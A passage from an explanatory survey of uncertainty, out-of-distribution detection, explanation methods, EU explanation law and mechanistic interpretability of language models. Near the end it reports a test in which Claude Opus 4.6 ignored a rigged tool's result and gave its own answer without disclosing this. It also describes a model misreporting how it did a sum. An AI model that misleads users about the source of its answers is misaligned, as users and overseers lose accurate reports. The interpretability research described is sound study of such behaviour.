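Unfamiliar input is harder to define for a language model trained on much of the web. Recent work often simplifies the problem by comparing inputs with the data used for fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task. *AP-OOD* (2026) tests detectors on a model fine-tuned to summarise news articles. It compares methods including Mahalanobis distances and perplexity, which is high when a model gives a text low probability. *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty* (2026) fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on easy science questions and measures its calibration on harder ones and on other question sets.

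Li and colleagues tested a language model, trained to predict whether one sentence follows from another, on sentence pairs from a different collection based on image captions. They report that it accepted about 95% of these pairs as familiar. The detection failed, but this isn't necessarily a reason to distrust the model's answers, since the same labels apply to the new pairs and the model may have labeled them correctly.

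An input can also be familiar in style but lack the facts needed to answer. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) separates this case from distribution shift. For example, a question to a chatbot about a drug dose may be in ordinary medical English but leave out the patient's weight. Nothing in the question would trigger a detector that looks for strange wording.

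### Handing a case to a person

A warning is useful only if it leads to some action. One option is abstention, also called selective prediction, in which the system answers when a score passes a threshold and otherwise hands the case to a person. Coverage is the share of cases the system answers. Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and the error rate among the answers that remain.

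Suppose a model diagnoses 1,000 patients. Of the 500 diagnoses it makes with 0.98 confidence, 10 are wrong. Of the 300 at 0.90, 30 are wrong, and of the 200 at 0.70, 60 are wrong.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Errors among answers | Patients left to doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100% | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 0 |
| 0.90 | 80% | 40 of 800 (5%) | 200 |
| 0.98 | 50% | 10 of 500 (2%) | 500 |

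Abstention helps patients only if doctors make fewer errors than the model on the cases they receive. The model gets 30% of the 200 least certain cases wrong. Abstaining on them prevents 20 errors if doctors get 20% wrong, but adds 20 if the cases are hard for everyone and doctors get 40% wrong. Raising the threshold to 0.98 makes sense only if doctors are wrong about fewer than 10% of the next 300 patients and have time to see them.

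The table also assumes that answers at a given confidence are correct as often as they were when the hospital chose the threshold. Ovadia and colleagues took classifiers that could name ten kinds of bacteria from their DNA and tested them on a mixture that included 60 other kinds. Even for the best method, fewer than 65% of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct. A hospital therefore needs a check for unfamiliar inputs as well as a confidence threshold, and neither replaces the other. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) notes that methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs generally do less well at catching wrong answers on familiar ones. A hospital faces both problems at once, but *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) observes that researchers have mostly evaluated them separately.

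### A case that passes both tests

Suppose a hospital uses both checks and accepts an answer only if the model is calibrated on recent patients, the confidence is at least 0.75, and a Mahalanobis detector classifies the scan as in-distribution. The model is the version of Model B that gives 0.8 to every scan from the portable machine and uses nothing else in the image.

One morning the fixed scanner breaks down, so a patient who would normally have used it has a portable scan instead. The model gives a score of 0.8, and its ECE on last year's patients was zero. The detector does not flag the scan, because the training data included hundreds of portable scans that produced similar activations. But the patient had a portable scan only because of the breakdown, and 20% of all patients are ill. If the two errors are equally harmful, the surgeon should wait, even though the score is above the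 threshold for operating.

Neither check has malfunctioned. The calibration test compared scores with outcomes when the sickest patients were still the ones who had portable scans. The detector compared this scan with earlier scans, and it does resemble them. The connection between the machine and the disease has since changed, and no single scan can show that. The screening clinic's scores went wrong in a similar way, although every visitor there might have resembled earlier cases.

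The hospital could also monitor all its scans together. It would soon notice that the share of patients scoring 0.8 had jumped from 20% to 100%. This monitoring is well worth having, but it would not help if a single patient had a portable scan because no porter was available.

A shortcut can even make the detector fail. If a model's activations reflect little besides the type of machine, a patient with a disease new to the model will produce the same activations as any other patient scanned on that machine, just as the dogs produced the activations of cats. A detector based on a separate model might avoid this problem, but it could not show that the first model was using a shortcut.

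When a detector raises an alarm, the surgeon still has to decide what to do, and most alarms may be false. Suppose ten of 1,000 patients are unfamiliar and the detector misses 17% of such cases, roughly the best result Rozumnyi and colleagues report for the strong classifier on NINCO, an older hand-checked collection. The detector catches about eight of the ten. Its threshold passes only 95% of familiar scans, so it also flags about 50 ordinary patients, and only about one alarm in seven is real. Doctors may soon learn to ignore the alarms, much as the Copenhagen dispatchers rarely acted properly on their alerts.

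Even a true alarm gives the surgeon little information. A squared distance of 16 could come from a metal implant beside the suspicious mass or from a new style of lettering in the corner of the image. She might order a different kind of scan because of the implant, while the lettering might be harmless. To decide what to do, she needs to know which part of the scan is unusual and whether the model used it to reach 0.8.

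## What users need from an explanation, and what feature scores and counterfactuals give them

An explanation of the 0.8 might show the surgeon which parts of the scan the model used. Other people want explanations for other reasons, and an explanation that suits one of them may be useless to another. In 2016 the American defence agency DARPA began the research programme that made explainable AI popular. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that the programme aimed to help the people who use AI systems, but they think its methods have mostly helped developers.

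### Four uses of an explanation

| Use | Who needs it | What the explanation has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Checking this answer | The surgeon | What the answer rests on, so that she can compare it with what she knows about the patient |
| Predicting when the model would answer differently | Anyone who will use the model again | How the answer changes when the case changes |
| Contesting or changing the outcome | The person decided about, such as a borrower whom a lender has refused | Which recorded facts counted against them, and what would have led to a different decision |
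| Finding a fault | The developer | Whether the model relies on something irrelevant or likely to change |

Suppose a faithful explanation attributes most of the 0.8 to the portable scanner. The developer has found a fault, and the surgeon knows to look for other evidence. But neither can tell from this explanation what the model would do with a scan from the fixed machine. For that they need an explanation with high simulatability, meaning one that lets an observer predict the model's answers to similar inputs.

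A rule that helps with one use of an explanation can hinder another. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* (Brankovic, Cook and colleagues, 2025) recommends that hospital screens show only highly relevant factors that a doctor can act on. A long stay in hospital, for example, predicts that a patient will get worse, but no doctor can undo it. This is good advice for a doctor choosing a treatment. But it might also keep the portable scanner off the surgeon's screen, because she can't treat anyone by changing the scanner. She would then miss the one fact that should make her doubt the answer.

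### LIME

The most common explanations are feature attributions, which score how much each part of the input contributed to the output. One way to compute them is LIME, the method that highlighted the snow in the wolf photographs. Ribeiro and colleagues designed it to work with any model, so it uses only the model's inputs and outputs.

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a message or patches of an image.
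2. Make many copies of the input with some parts removed at random, and run the model on each copy.
3. Give each copy z a weight π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ controls how fast the weight falls with distance.
4. Fit a simple model g that adds up one score for each part present and uses only a few parts. The best g is the one that minimises Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², where f is the model under study.
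5. Show the user the scores.

Suppose the surgeon's model uses only two findings, a mass on the scan and a raised blood marker, and her patient has both. Each finding can be present or absent, which gives four versions of the case, so LIME can run the model on all four. The weights here are invented.

| Version of the case | Model's probability | Weight | Simple model's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
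| Mass and raised marker (the patient) | 0.8 | 1 | 0.76 |
| Mass only | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.38 |
| Raised marker only | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.10 |

The best-fitting simple model starts from −0.10 and adds 0.48 for the mass and 0.38 for the marker. From 0.48 and 0.38, the surgeon could reasonably conclude that both findings mattered and the mass mattered somewhat more, but she could not tell that neither finding does much without the other. A sum of separate effects cannot express that dependence, which is why the simple model gives an impossible probability of −0.10 to a patient with neither finding.

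Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits and showing the user the result. They also point out that the choice of parts can hide the reason for an answer. For example, if a model labels a photograph "retro" because of its sepia tone, no single patch is responsible.

### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a game's winnings among players who earned them together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied his method to features, and their software, SHAP, became one of the most popular explanation tools. The method adds features one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders.

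With no findings, the surgeon's model gives 0.1. If the mass arrives first, it raises the prediction to 0.3, a change of 0.2, and the marker then raises it to 0.8, a change of 0.5. If the marker arrives first, it adds 0.1 and the mass then adds 0.6. So the Shapley values are

mass: (0.2 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.4

marker: (0.5 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.3

They add up to 0.7, exactly the difference between 0.8 and 0.1. For a set F of n features, the general formula is

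φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here v(S) is the prediction when only the features in S are present, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out feature i. The factorials give the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so software usually estimates the values from a sample of them.

Shapley values are appealing because they are the only scores that meet four reasonable requirements. The scores must add up to the whole difference, features that always contribute equally must get equal scores, a feature that never changes the prediction must get zero, and the scores for a sum of two models must be the sums of the two models' scores. But someone has to decide what it means for a feature to be "absent". A program cannot simply delete a blood result, so it may substitute the average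 patient's result or one from a random patient, and this choice can change the scores.

Even correct scores can mislead a doctor. Afroogh and colleagues discuss suppressor variables, which are unrelated to the outcome but improve the model's use of another variable. Suppose the blood marker rises with both the disease and dehydration. A good model would use a hydration test to correct for this, so hydration might get a high score although it has nothing to do with the disease. A doctor who saw it near the top of the list might reject a sound prediction. Brankovic and colleagues warn that the scores also don't show causes. A score of 0.3 for the marker is no reason to think that lowering the marker would help the patient.

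### When methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American companies who regularly used explanation tools. Twenty-two almost always applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Most cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one counted for or against the prediction. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another.

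Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, so two lists of five with three shared features score 0.6. They applied the measures to six explanation methods on four datasets and found that the methods often disagreed, whatever the type of model. They then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

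Two methods can give different answers without either being wrong. Suppose two lenders each use a model that predicts the risk of default from a past bankruptcy and a recent missed payment, and an applicant has both.

| Applicant's record | Lender A's model | Lender B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Bankruptcy only | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Missed payment only | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Both | 0.8 | 0.8 |
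| *Shapley value of the bankruptcy* | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| *Shapley value of the missed payment* | 0.55 | 0.55 |

At lender A, the bankruptcy has a Shapley value of (0.4 − 0.1) / 2 = 0.15, so it appears to have raised the predicted risk. But if LIME gave almost all its weight to the nearest versions of the case, it would give the bankruptcy a score of −0.1, because the predicted risk would be 0.9 without it, perhaps because the bankruptcy cleared the applicant's other debts. Both scores are correct, though a data scientist who saw them would call them contradictory. The Shapley value averages the bankruptcy's effect over two starting points, while LIME here describes only its effect close to the applicant.

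A more serious problem, also shown in the table, is that nobody could tell from the scores which lender's model they were looking at. The two models give the applicant the same prediction and the same Shapley values, but without the bankruptcy the predicted risk would rise to 0.9 at lender A and fall to 0.6 at lender B.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove a general result of this kind in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. It covers every method whose scores add up to the whole difference between the model's prediction for the case and its baseline prediction, and whose scores for the sum of two models equal the sum of the two models' scores. Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks. If the models are as flexible as neural networks, someone who sees only these scores may do no better than random guessing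 at whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the prediction. This is because the scores summarise how the model behaves between the baseline and the case, and a flexible model can behave in almost any way near the case without changing the scores. The same limit applies to telling whether a model relies on an irrelevant feature and to finding what a person could change to get another decision.

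This is a worst-case result. Many real models may behave more simply than the ones in the proof, but the scores do not show whether a particular model does. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on suitable inputs. A lender who wants to know how the bankruptcy affects this applicant's prediction can remove it from the record and run the model once more, which gives a definite answer.

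*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) tries to reduce the disagreement by training models so that explanation methods agree about them, which lets developers control how much the methods disagree. Agreement may make a developer's work easier, but it is weak evidence of faithfulness, since methods with the same flaw can agree and be wrong. Brankovic and colleagues add that some disagreements are harmless. If one method ranks a patient's breathing rate first and another ranks oxygen flow first, both direct the doctor to the lungs.

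### Altered inputs and poor calibration

LIME and Shapley values both depend on the model's outputs for altered inputs, which are often out-of-distribution (unlike anything in the training data). A scan with a grey square over the mass is one example. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (Decker, Tresp and Buettner, 2025) found that common models were often badly calibrated on such inputs, and that this made the explanations worse.

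In the surgeon's example, the model gives 0.2 when the mass is hidden and the marker is raised. Suppose 35% of the patients whose scans produce this output have the disease. Replacing 0.2 with 0.35 lowers the mass's Shapley value from 0.4 to 0.325 and raises the marker's from 0.3 to 0.375, so the marker now ranks first.

Ordinary temperature scaling did not reliably help. For one image network, it increased the largest calibration error from 0.262 to 0.306. (This error is calculated differently from the ECE, so the two are not comparable.) Decker and colleagues instead fitted a separate temperature for each level of alteration, defined by the fraction of the input that was missing. This reduced the largest error by more than 80% in all the image models they tested, and by 7% to 92% in models of tabular data.

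The explanations improved too. To test them, the researchers removed the features that the explanations ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much worse it became. On electricity price data, removing the top three features raised the loss by 24% with the original rankings and by 33% with the recalibrated ones, so the new rankings were better at identifying important features. The explanations also changed less when the input changed slightly. These experiments are better evidence than the paper's theorem about single explanations. At 95% confidence, the theorem's bound on the average squared error is nearly 5, but this error can never exceed 4 because two Shapley values for a probability differ by at most 2.

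The correction changes what the scores describe. The model does give 0.2 when the mass is hidden, which a developer looking for faults should know. The corrected scores come closer to measuring how much the mass and the marker reveal about the disease, which is probably more useful to the surgeon.

### Similar cases as evidence

An explanation can also consist of past cases. A program compares the new patient's activations with those of stored patients, finds perhaps the 20 closest, and shows the surgeon their scans and eventual diagnoses. If 14 of the 20 had the disease, she has evidence that does not depend on the model's probability. She can also judge from the scans whether these patients resemble hers.

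Some models base their answer directly on the similar cases. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for example, predicts the most common outcome among them, so showing them is a faithful explanation. A neural network doesn't usually use stored patients to compute its 0.8, so the cases are extra evidence about the patient. They show which patients the network treats as similar, but not why.

Because the group is small, 14 out of 20 is only a rough guide to the true rate. Which patients count as similar also depends on the network's activations. If these mostly reflect the type of scanner, the surgeon will see 20 patients from the portable machine. She might notice this if the program shows her where each scan came from. The program should also show the whole group, including the healthy patients, because showing only three patients, all with the disease, could make a doubtful prediction look certain.

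### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation states what change to the input would have changed the model's answer. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) made the idea popular in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They wanted to help people understand a decision, contest it, and see what they could change to get a better one in future, without companies having to publish their models. Their method searches for an altered input x′ that minimises

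λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part penalises answers far from the desired one, y′, and the second penalises changes to the original input x. The number λ sets the balance between them, and the program raises λ until the answer is close enough to y′.

Suppose a lender gives applicants one point for every €1,000 of income, takes away two for every €1,000 of debt, and adds five for every year in their current job. It approves anyone with at least 40 points. An applicant who earns €30,000, owes €5,000 and has been in her job for two years gets 30 − 10 + 10 = 30 points, so the lender refuses her. Each of these changes would have brought her to 40:

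- an income of €40,000
- no debt
- four years in her job
- €4,000 more income together with €3,000 less debt

All four statements are true, and there are endless other combinations. Finding the smallest change still requires someone to decide how to compare euros with years. Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that feature typically varies between people. If incomes typically vary by €20,000, debts by €4,000 and time in a job by five years, the first three changes have sizes of 0.5, 1.25 and 0.4, so the program would report the extra years. If time in a job varied by only two years, it would report the income instead.

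This freedom matters most to someone who wants to contest a decision. If the lender also took away points for the applicant's postcode, it could give her a true statement about her income without mentioning the postcode. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering several different counterfactuals, which makes such an omission less likely but does not rule it out.

Following the advice may not work either. If the applicant took a new job at €40,000, her time in the job would drop to zero and she would have 40 − 10 + 0 = 30 points, the same as before. A counterfactual changes the input and holds everything else fixed, but in practice one change often brings others. The lender may also have replaced its model by the time she applies again.

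Counterfactuals are faithful to the model in a way that anyone with access to it can check, by making the change and running the model again. If the surgeon knew that the model would give 0.2 without the mass, she could look hard at the mass. But the same statement isn't medical advice. The pneumonia models would have predicted a higher risk for an asthmatic patient without the asthma because of how asthmatic patients had been treated in the past. With images, the smallest change that alters the answer is often a scatter of pixels too faint to see, which explains nothing to a doctor. Brankovic and colleagues add that what-if explanations may demand too much thought in intensive care, where feature scores are quicker to read.

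### What the law requires

European law gives some people a right to an explanation, and a recent ruling deals directly with counterfactuals. The Court of Justice of the European Union describes the case, C-203/22, in a press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria's automated assessment had found her credit insufficient. She asked how the assessment had been made. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a significant decision about them is based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German company SCHUFA, the Court had held that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if another company draws strongly on it.

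In its judgment of 27 February 2025 (full text on BAILII), the Court held that the customer had a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a form she can understand. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

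The word "actually" suggests that the explanation must be faithful as well as plausible. According to the Austrian court, Dun & Bradstreet had sent the customer information showing that her credit was very good, but in its real assessment it had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The Court of Justice held that the company had to explain how it had reached that assessment.

The Court said the Austrian court "could, inter alia, find" it sufficient to tell the customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. A counterfactual explanation may therefore satisfy the law in a case like hers, but the Court did not require one or hold that one would always be enough.

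The EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. According to the consolidated text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when an organisation makes a decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain to them the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it does not require a fully automatic decision, so it can cover a bank employee who refuses a loan after reading a model's score. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, has published an argument that it may have limited practical effect alongside the GDPR.

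Article 86 covers systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which includes tools for assessing creditworthiness and selecting job applicants. A model that helps a surgeon diagnose a disease would usually fall under the Act's rules for medical devices, in a different annex, so her patient would usually have no right under Article 86. The GDPR right would probably not apply either, because the surgeon makes the decision herself.

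Article 86 has no start date of its own, so it has applied since 2 August 2026, the general date of application of the EU AI Act. An Austrian government guide for consumers, Sozialministerium (2025), gave that date for the right, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general date did not change when the EU amended the Act in July 2026. However, the rules that classify the systems in Annex III as high-risk will not apply until 2 December 2027, as Holistic AI's *Article 113* sets out. It is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then.

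Many existing systems may be exempt for longer. As amended by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use before the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A bank that keeps its old scoring model unchanged might therefore never owe its customers an explanation under Article 86, though it could still owe them one under the GDPR.

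### Models simple enough to read

If the surgeon's model used only two findings, she would not need LIME or Shapley values. The four probabilities in the table would be the whole model, and anyone could use them to work out the scores and every counterfactual. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, Rudin (2019) argues for using models of this kind.

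1. A separate explanation of a complex model cannot match the model everywhere. If it did, it could replace the model.
2. The explanation is therefore wrong in some cases, and its user can't tell which. A simple model that agrees with the original for 90% of patients misdescribes it for the other 10%.
3. Many important decisions rest on tables of meaningful facts, such as age or previous convictions. On such data, a carefully built simple model is often about as accurate as a complex one.
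4. Builders should therefore use models that people can read directly, unless they can show that no readable model performs well enough.

Rudin's best-known example is a list of rules that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. On records from one county in Florida, these rules were about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts have used and whose formula is secret. A defendant could check in a minute whether the prediction was based on the right number of offences. The pneumonia research also supports Rudin, because Caruana and colleagues' readable model did about as well as the neural networks.

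The first reply is that complex models are often more accurate than simple ones, as Krishna and colleagues note, which is why so many researchers try to explain them afterwards. If a readable model misses more cancers, some patients will be harmed. A hospital can measure the difference in accuracy by building both models. It should test them on patients from elsewhere, because some of the complex model's advantage may come from shortcuts, as with the classifier that did better on held-out messages about religion but worse on web pages.

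A harder problem is that for many tasks nobody has found a readable model that works. A scan has millions of pixels, and no single pixel means anything to a doctor, so even a simple weighted sum of them would be unreadable. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly argue that no user can take in a model with hundreds or thousands of important features, even if every weight is visible. Engineers sometimes compromise by training a neural network to measure named findings, such as the width of a mass, and combining the measurements in a short formula. A doctor can then check the measurements against the scan and work through the formula, but the network that produced them is no easier to read.

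This compromise is even less workable for language models. A doctor may ask one about a drug dose and then have it summarise a patient's notes, and no short list of findings would cover both requests. Replacing a language model with a readable one is not realistic, so anyone who wants to know how the original reached an answer has to study the network itself.

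## Explanations drawn from a model's internal mechanisms

The hospital could print every activation that the surgeon's model computed to reach 0.8. The printout would be a complete and faithful record, but it would not help her, because it would be a huge list of unlabelled numbers. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what such numbers represent and how a network combines them into an answer. The experiments below all use language models.

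### Splitting activations into features

Most neurons, the units that each produce one activation, respond to several unrelated things, so labeling a neuron with one concept rarely works. Researchers suspect this happens because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, and so spread each concept over many neurons that also help represent others.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that rewrites a list of activations h as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers call these items features, although they are not the input features of earlier sections:

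h ≈ Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the pattern of activations that belongs to feature i, and aᵢ, which is never negative, is how strongly that feature is present. In a common version, training minimises

‖h − Σᵢ aᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σᵢ aᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many features at once.

Suppose a layer of the surgeon's model has only two activations, and the dictionary has three features: a mass (1, 0), an implant (0, 1) and a portable scanner (0.6, 0.8). One patient's activations are (1.2, 1.6), which equals 2 times the scanner feature, or 1.2 times the mass plus 1.6 times the implant. The penalty is lower for the scanner, whose strength is 2, than for the mass and implant, whose strengths add up to 2.8, so the scanner is chosen. Preferring the lower penalty is usually sensible because most inputs involve only a few of the dictionary's concepts, but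 this patient may actually have a mass and an implant.

Researchers name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, and they can get the name wrong. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe a feature they first took to represent sums ending in 5. It actually represented adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

A correctly named feature may also have little to do with the answer. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some features responded strongly to a particular name, but when Munigety removed fifteen of them at once, the model still preferred the right name on 98% of test prompts. To explain an answer, researchers have to find out which features it depended on.

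### Tracing one answer through the network

Ameisen and colleagues do this with an attribution graph, a diagram of how features led from one prompt to one answer.

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that uses features to imitate the calculations of the model's neurons. The largest one for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at a typical token.
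2. Run the model on the prompt and record the active features. Add "error nodes" for whatever the features fail to reproduce.
3. Calculate how much each feature adds to each later feature and to the answer. A feature with a strength of 2 and a connection of 0.5 adds 1.
4. Remove the features that contribute least. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and loses about a fifth of the behaviour explained.
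5. Group related features by hand and follow the paths from prompt to answer.
6. Suppress or replace a group of features in the original model, and check that its answer changes as the graph predicts.

The last step is essential because the graph describes an imitation of the model. In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

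### A diagnosis and a sum

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this method on a medical case in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt describing a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about if limited to one. The model's most likely answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine, which are both signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy complication that the prompt did not name.

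In the attribution graph, features for the patient's condition activated features for pre-eclampsia, which activated features for its other symptoms. Pregnancy contributed most to the pre-eclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active. When the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features, the model's most likely answer became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder disease.

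A doctor could use an account like this to see which diagnosis the question was meant to test and which findings had counted most towards it, and the suppression experiment is good evidence that the answer depended on that diagnosis. But the researchers chose a textbook case, and they warn that this result does not justify trusting a model's medical answers without an expert. Another of their graphs was harder to interpret. For a man with worsening breathlessness and swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, which would help to distinguish two likely heart conditions. The researchers could not tell whether the model had compared how common chest pain is in each.

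Their second case was the sum 36 + 59. The model used two parallel paths. One estimated the result at about 92, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that it ended in 5. Together they gave 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the graph for this conversation contained the same parallel paths as before.

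The answer was right, but the model's plausible description of its method was not faithful. This would matter to someone deciding whether to trust the model with longer sums, because carrying works for numbers of any length, while a rough estimate combined with a final digit leaves the middle digits of a long sum undetermined.

### How often tracing succeeds

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even in those cases the graphs capture only a small part of what the model computed.

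Attention, the part of a language model that moves information between words, is a common cause of failure. The original method takes as given which earlier words the model draws on, without explaining why it draws on them. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer "B" only to a feature for text that follows "(b)". It left out how the model had identified 1945 as correct, which is the part a user would want to know. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) added explanations of attention to the graphs.

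The method can also fail when the prompt is unusual. In one test, a user asked for malicious software in scrambled spelling and random capitals, and the model refused. The researchers could not trace the refusal back to the scrambled words because nearly all the nodes for those words were error nodes. This is a serious weakness for anyone deciding about a single case, because an explanation would be most valuable when the input is unfamiliar.

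A graph can look complete and still misdescribe the computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small artificial model whose workings are known. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a set of single steps that gave the same output, a change favored by the penalty on using many features. In the Dallas example, a graph with this fault would connect "Dallas" straight to "Austin" and leave out Texas. The evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary.

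Experiments on the original model can catch some of these errors. Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time and compared the effects on other features with those the graphs implied. The two agreed well but imperfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.72. Predictions of a change's effects were much less accurate many layers later than a few layers later.

### Turning activations into sentences

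Attribution graphs take training to read. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) describes a method that produces ordinary sentences instead. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study, trained together.

1. Run the original model on a text and record its activations h at one token, in a middle or late layer.
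2. Feed h to the first copy, the verbalizer, which writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. Feed z, without h, to the second copy, the reconstructor, which turns the text back into a list of activations, AR(z).
4. Measure the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the original activations and the reconstructed ones.
5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce this loss, and reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a smaller one.

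The loss is

L = E ‖h − AR(z)‖²

where E stands for the average over many texts and descriptions. Researchers usually report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares this loss with the loss from always guessing the average activations, h̄:

FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

If guessing the average gives a loss of 0.5 and the NLA gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. A perfect reconstruction scores 1.

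Unmodified copies of the model wrote nonsense when given activations, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on text summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the summaries after reading each text and guessing what a language model would need to keep track of at that point. After this initial training, the FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

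A description can achieve a low loss without being true or even readable. The two copies could in principle develop a private code in which, for example, "greyhound" means bakeries. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the words' ordinary meanings.

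### A right answer from an undisclosed source

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that it sometimes ignored the output of its tools. In one test, a user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model's instructions said that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, but also that it should report results accurately. It answered 491 and did not mention that the tool had returned 492.

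The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before it called the tool, and later used that stored answer instead of the tool's result. Some descriptions also mentioned deception and an incorrect result, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore concluded that the model had registered the conflict at that point and had not planned to deceive.

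They checked this account with an attribution graph. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model processed the original problem, before any tool had run. The final answer drew on both the stored result and the tool's output, but more on the stored result. Since the two methods work differently, their agreement makes the account considerably more credible. Suppressing the "ends in 91" features would be an even stronger test, because the answer should change to 492 if the account is right.

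The user got a correct answer but was misled about where it came from. Someone who asks for code to be run presumably wants the reliability of a calculator, and can't tell that the number came from the model's internal arithmetic instead. In this case that arithmetic was more accurate than the tool. On a harder problem with a working tool, the model's own answer might be wrong, and if the model again favored it over the tool's result, the user would receive a wrong answer that appeared to come from the code.

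### How far to believe the descriptions

The 491 case worked well partly because the researchers could check the description against other evidence. Many of an NLA's claims about the input text are false. In one example from *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026), the text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description called him Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell.

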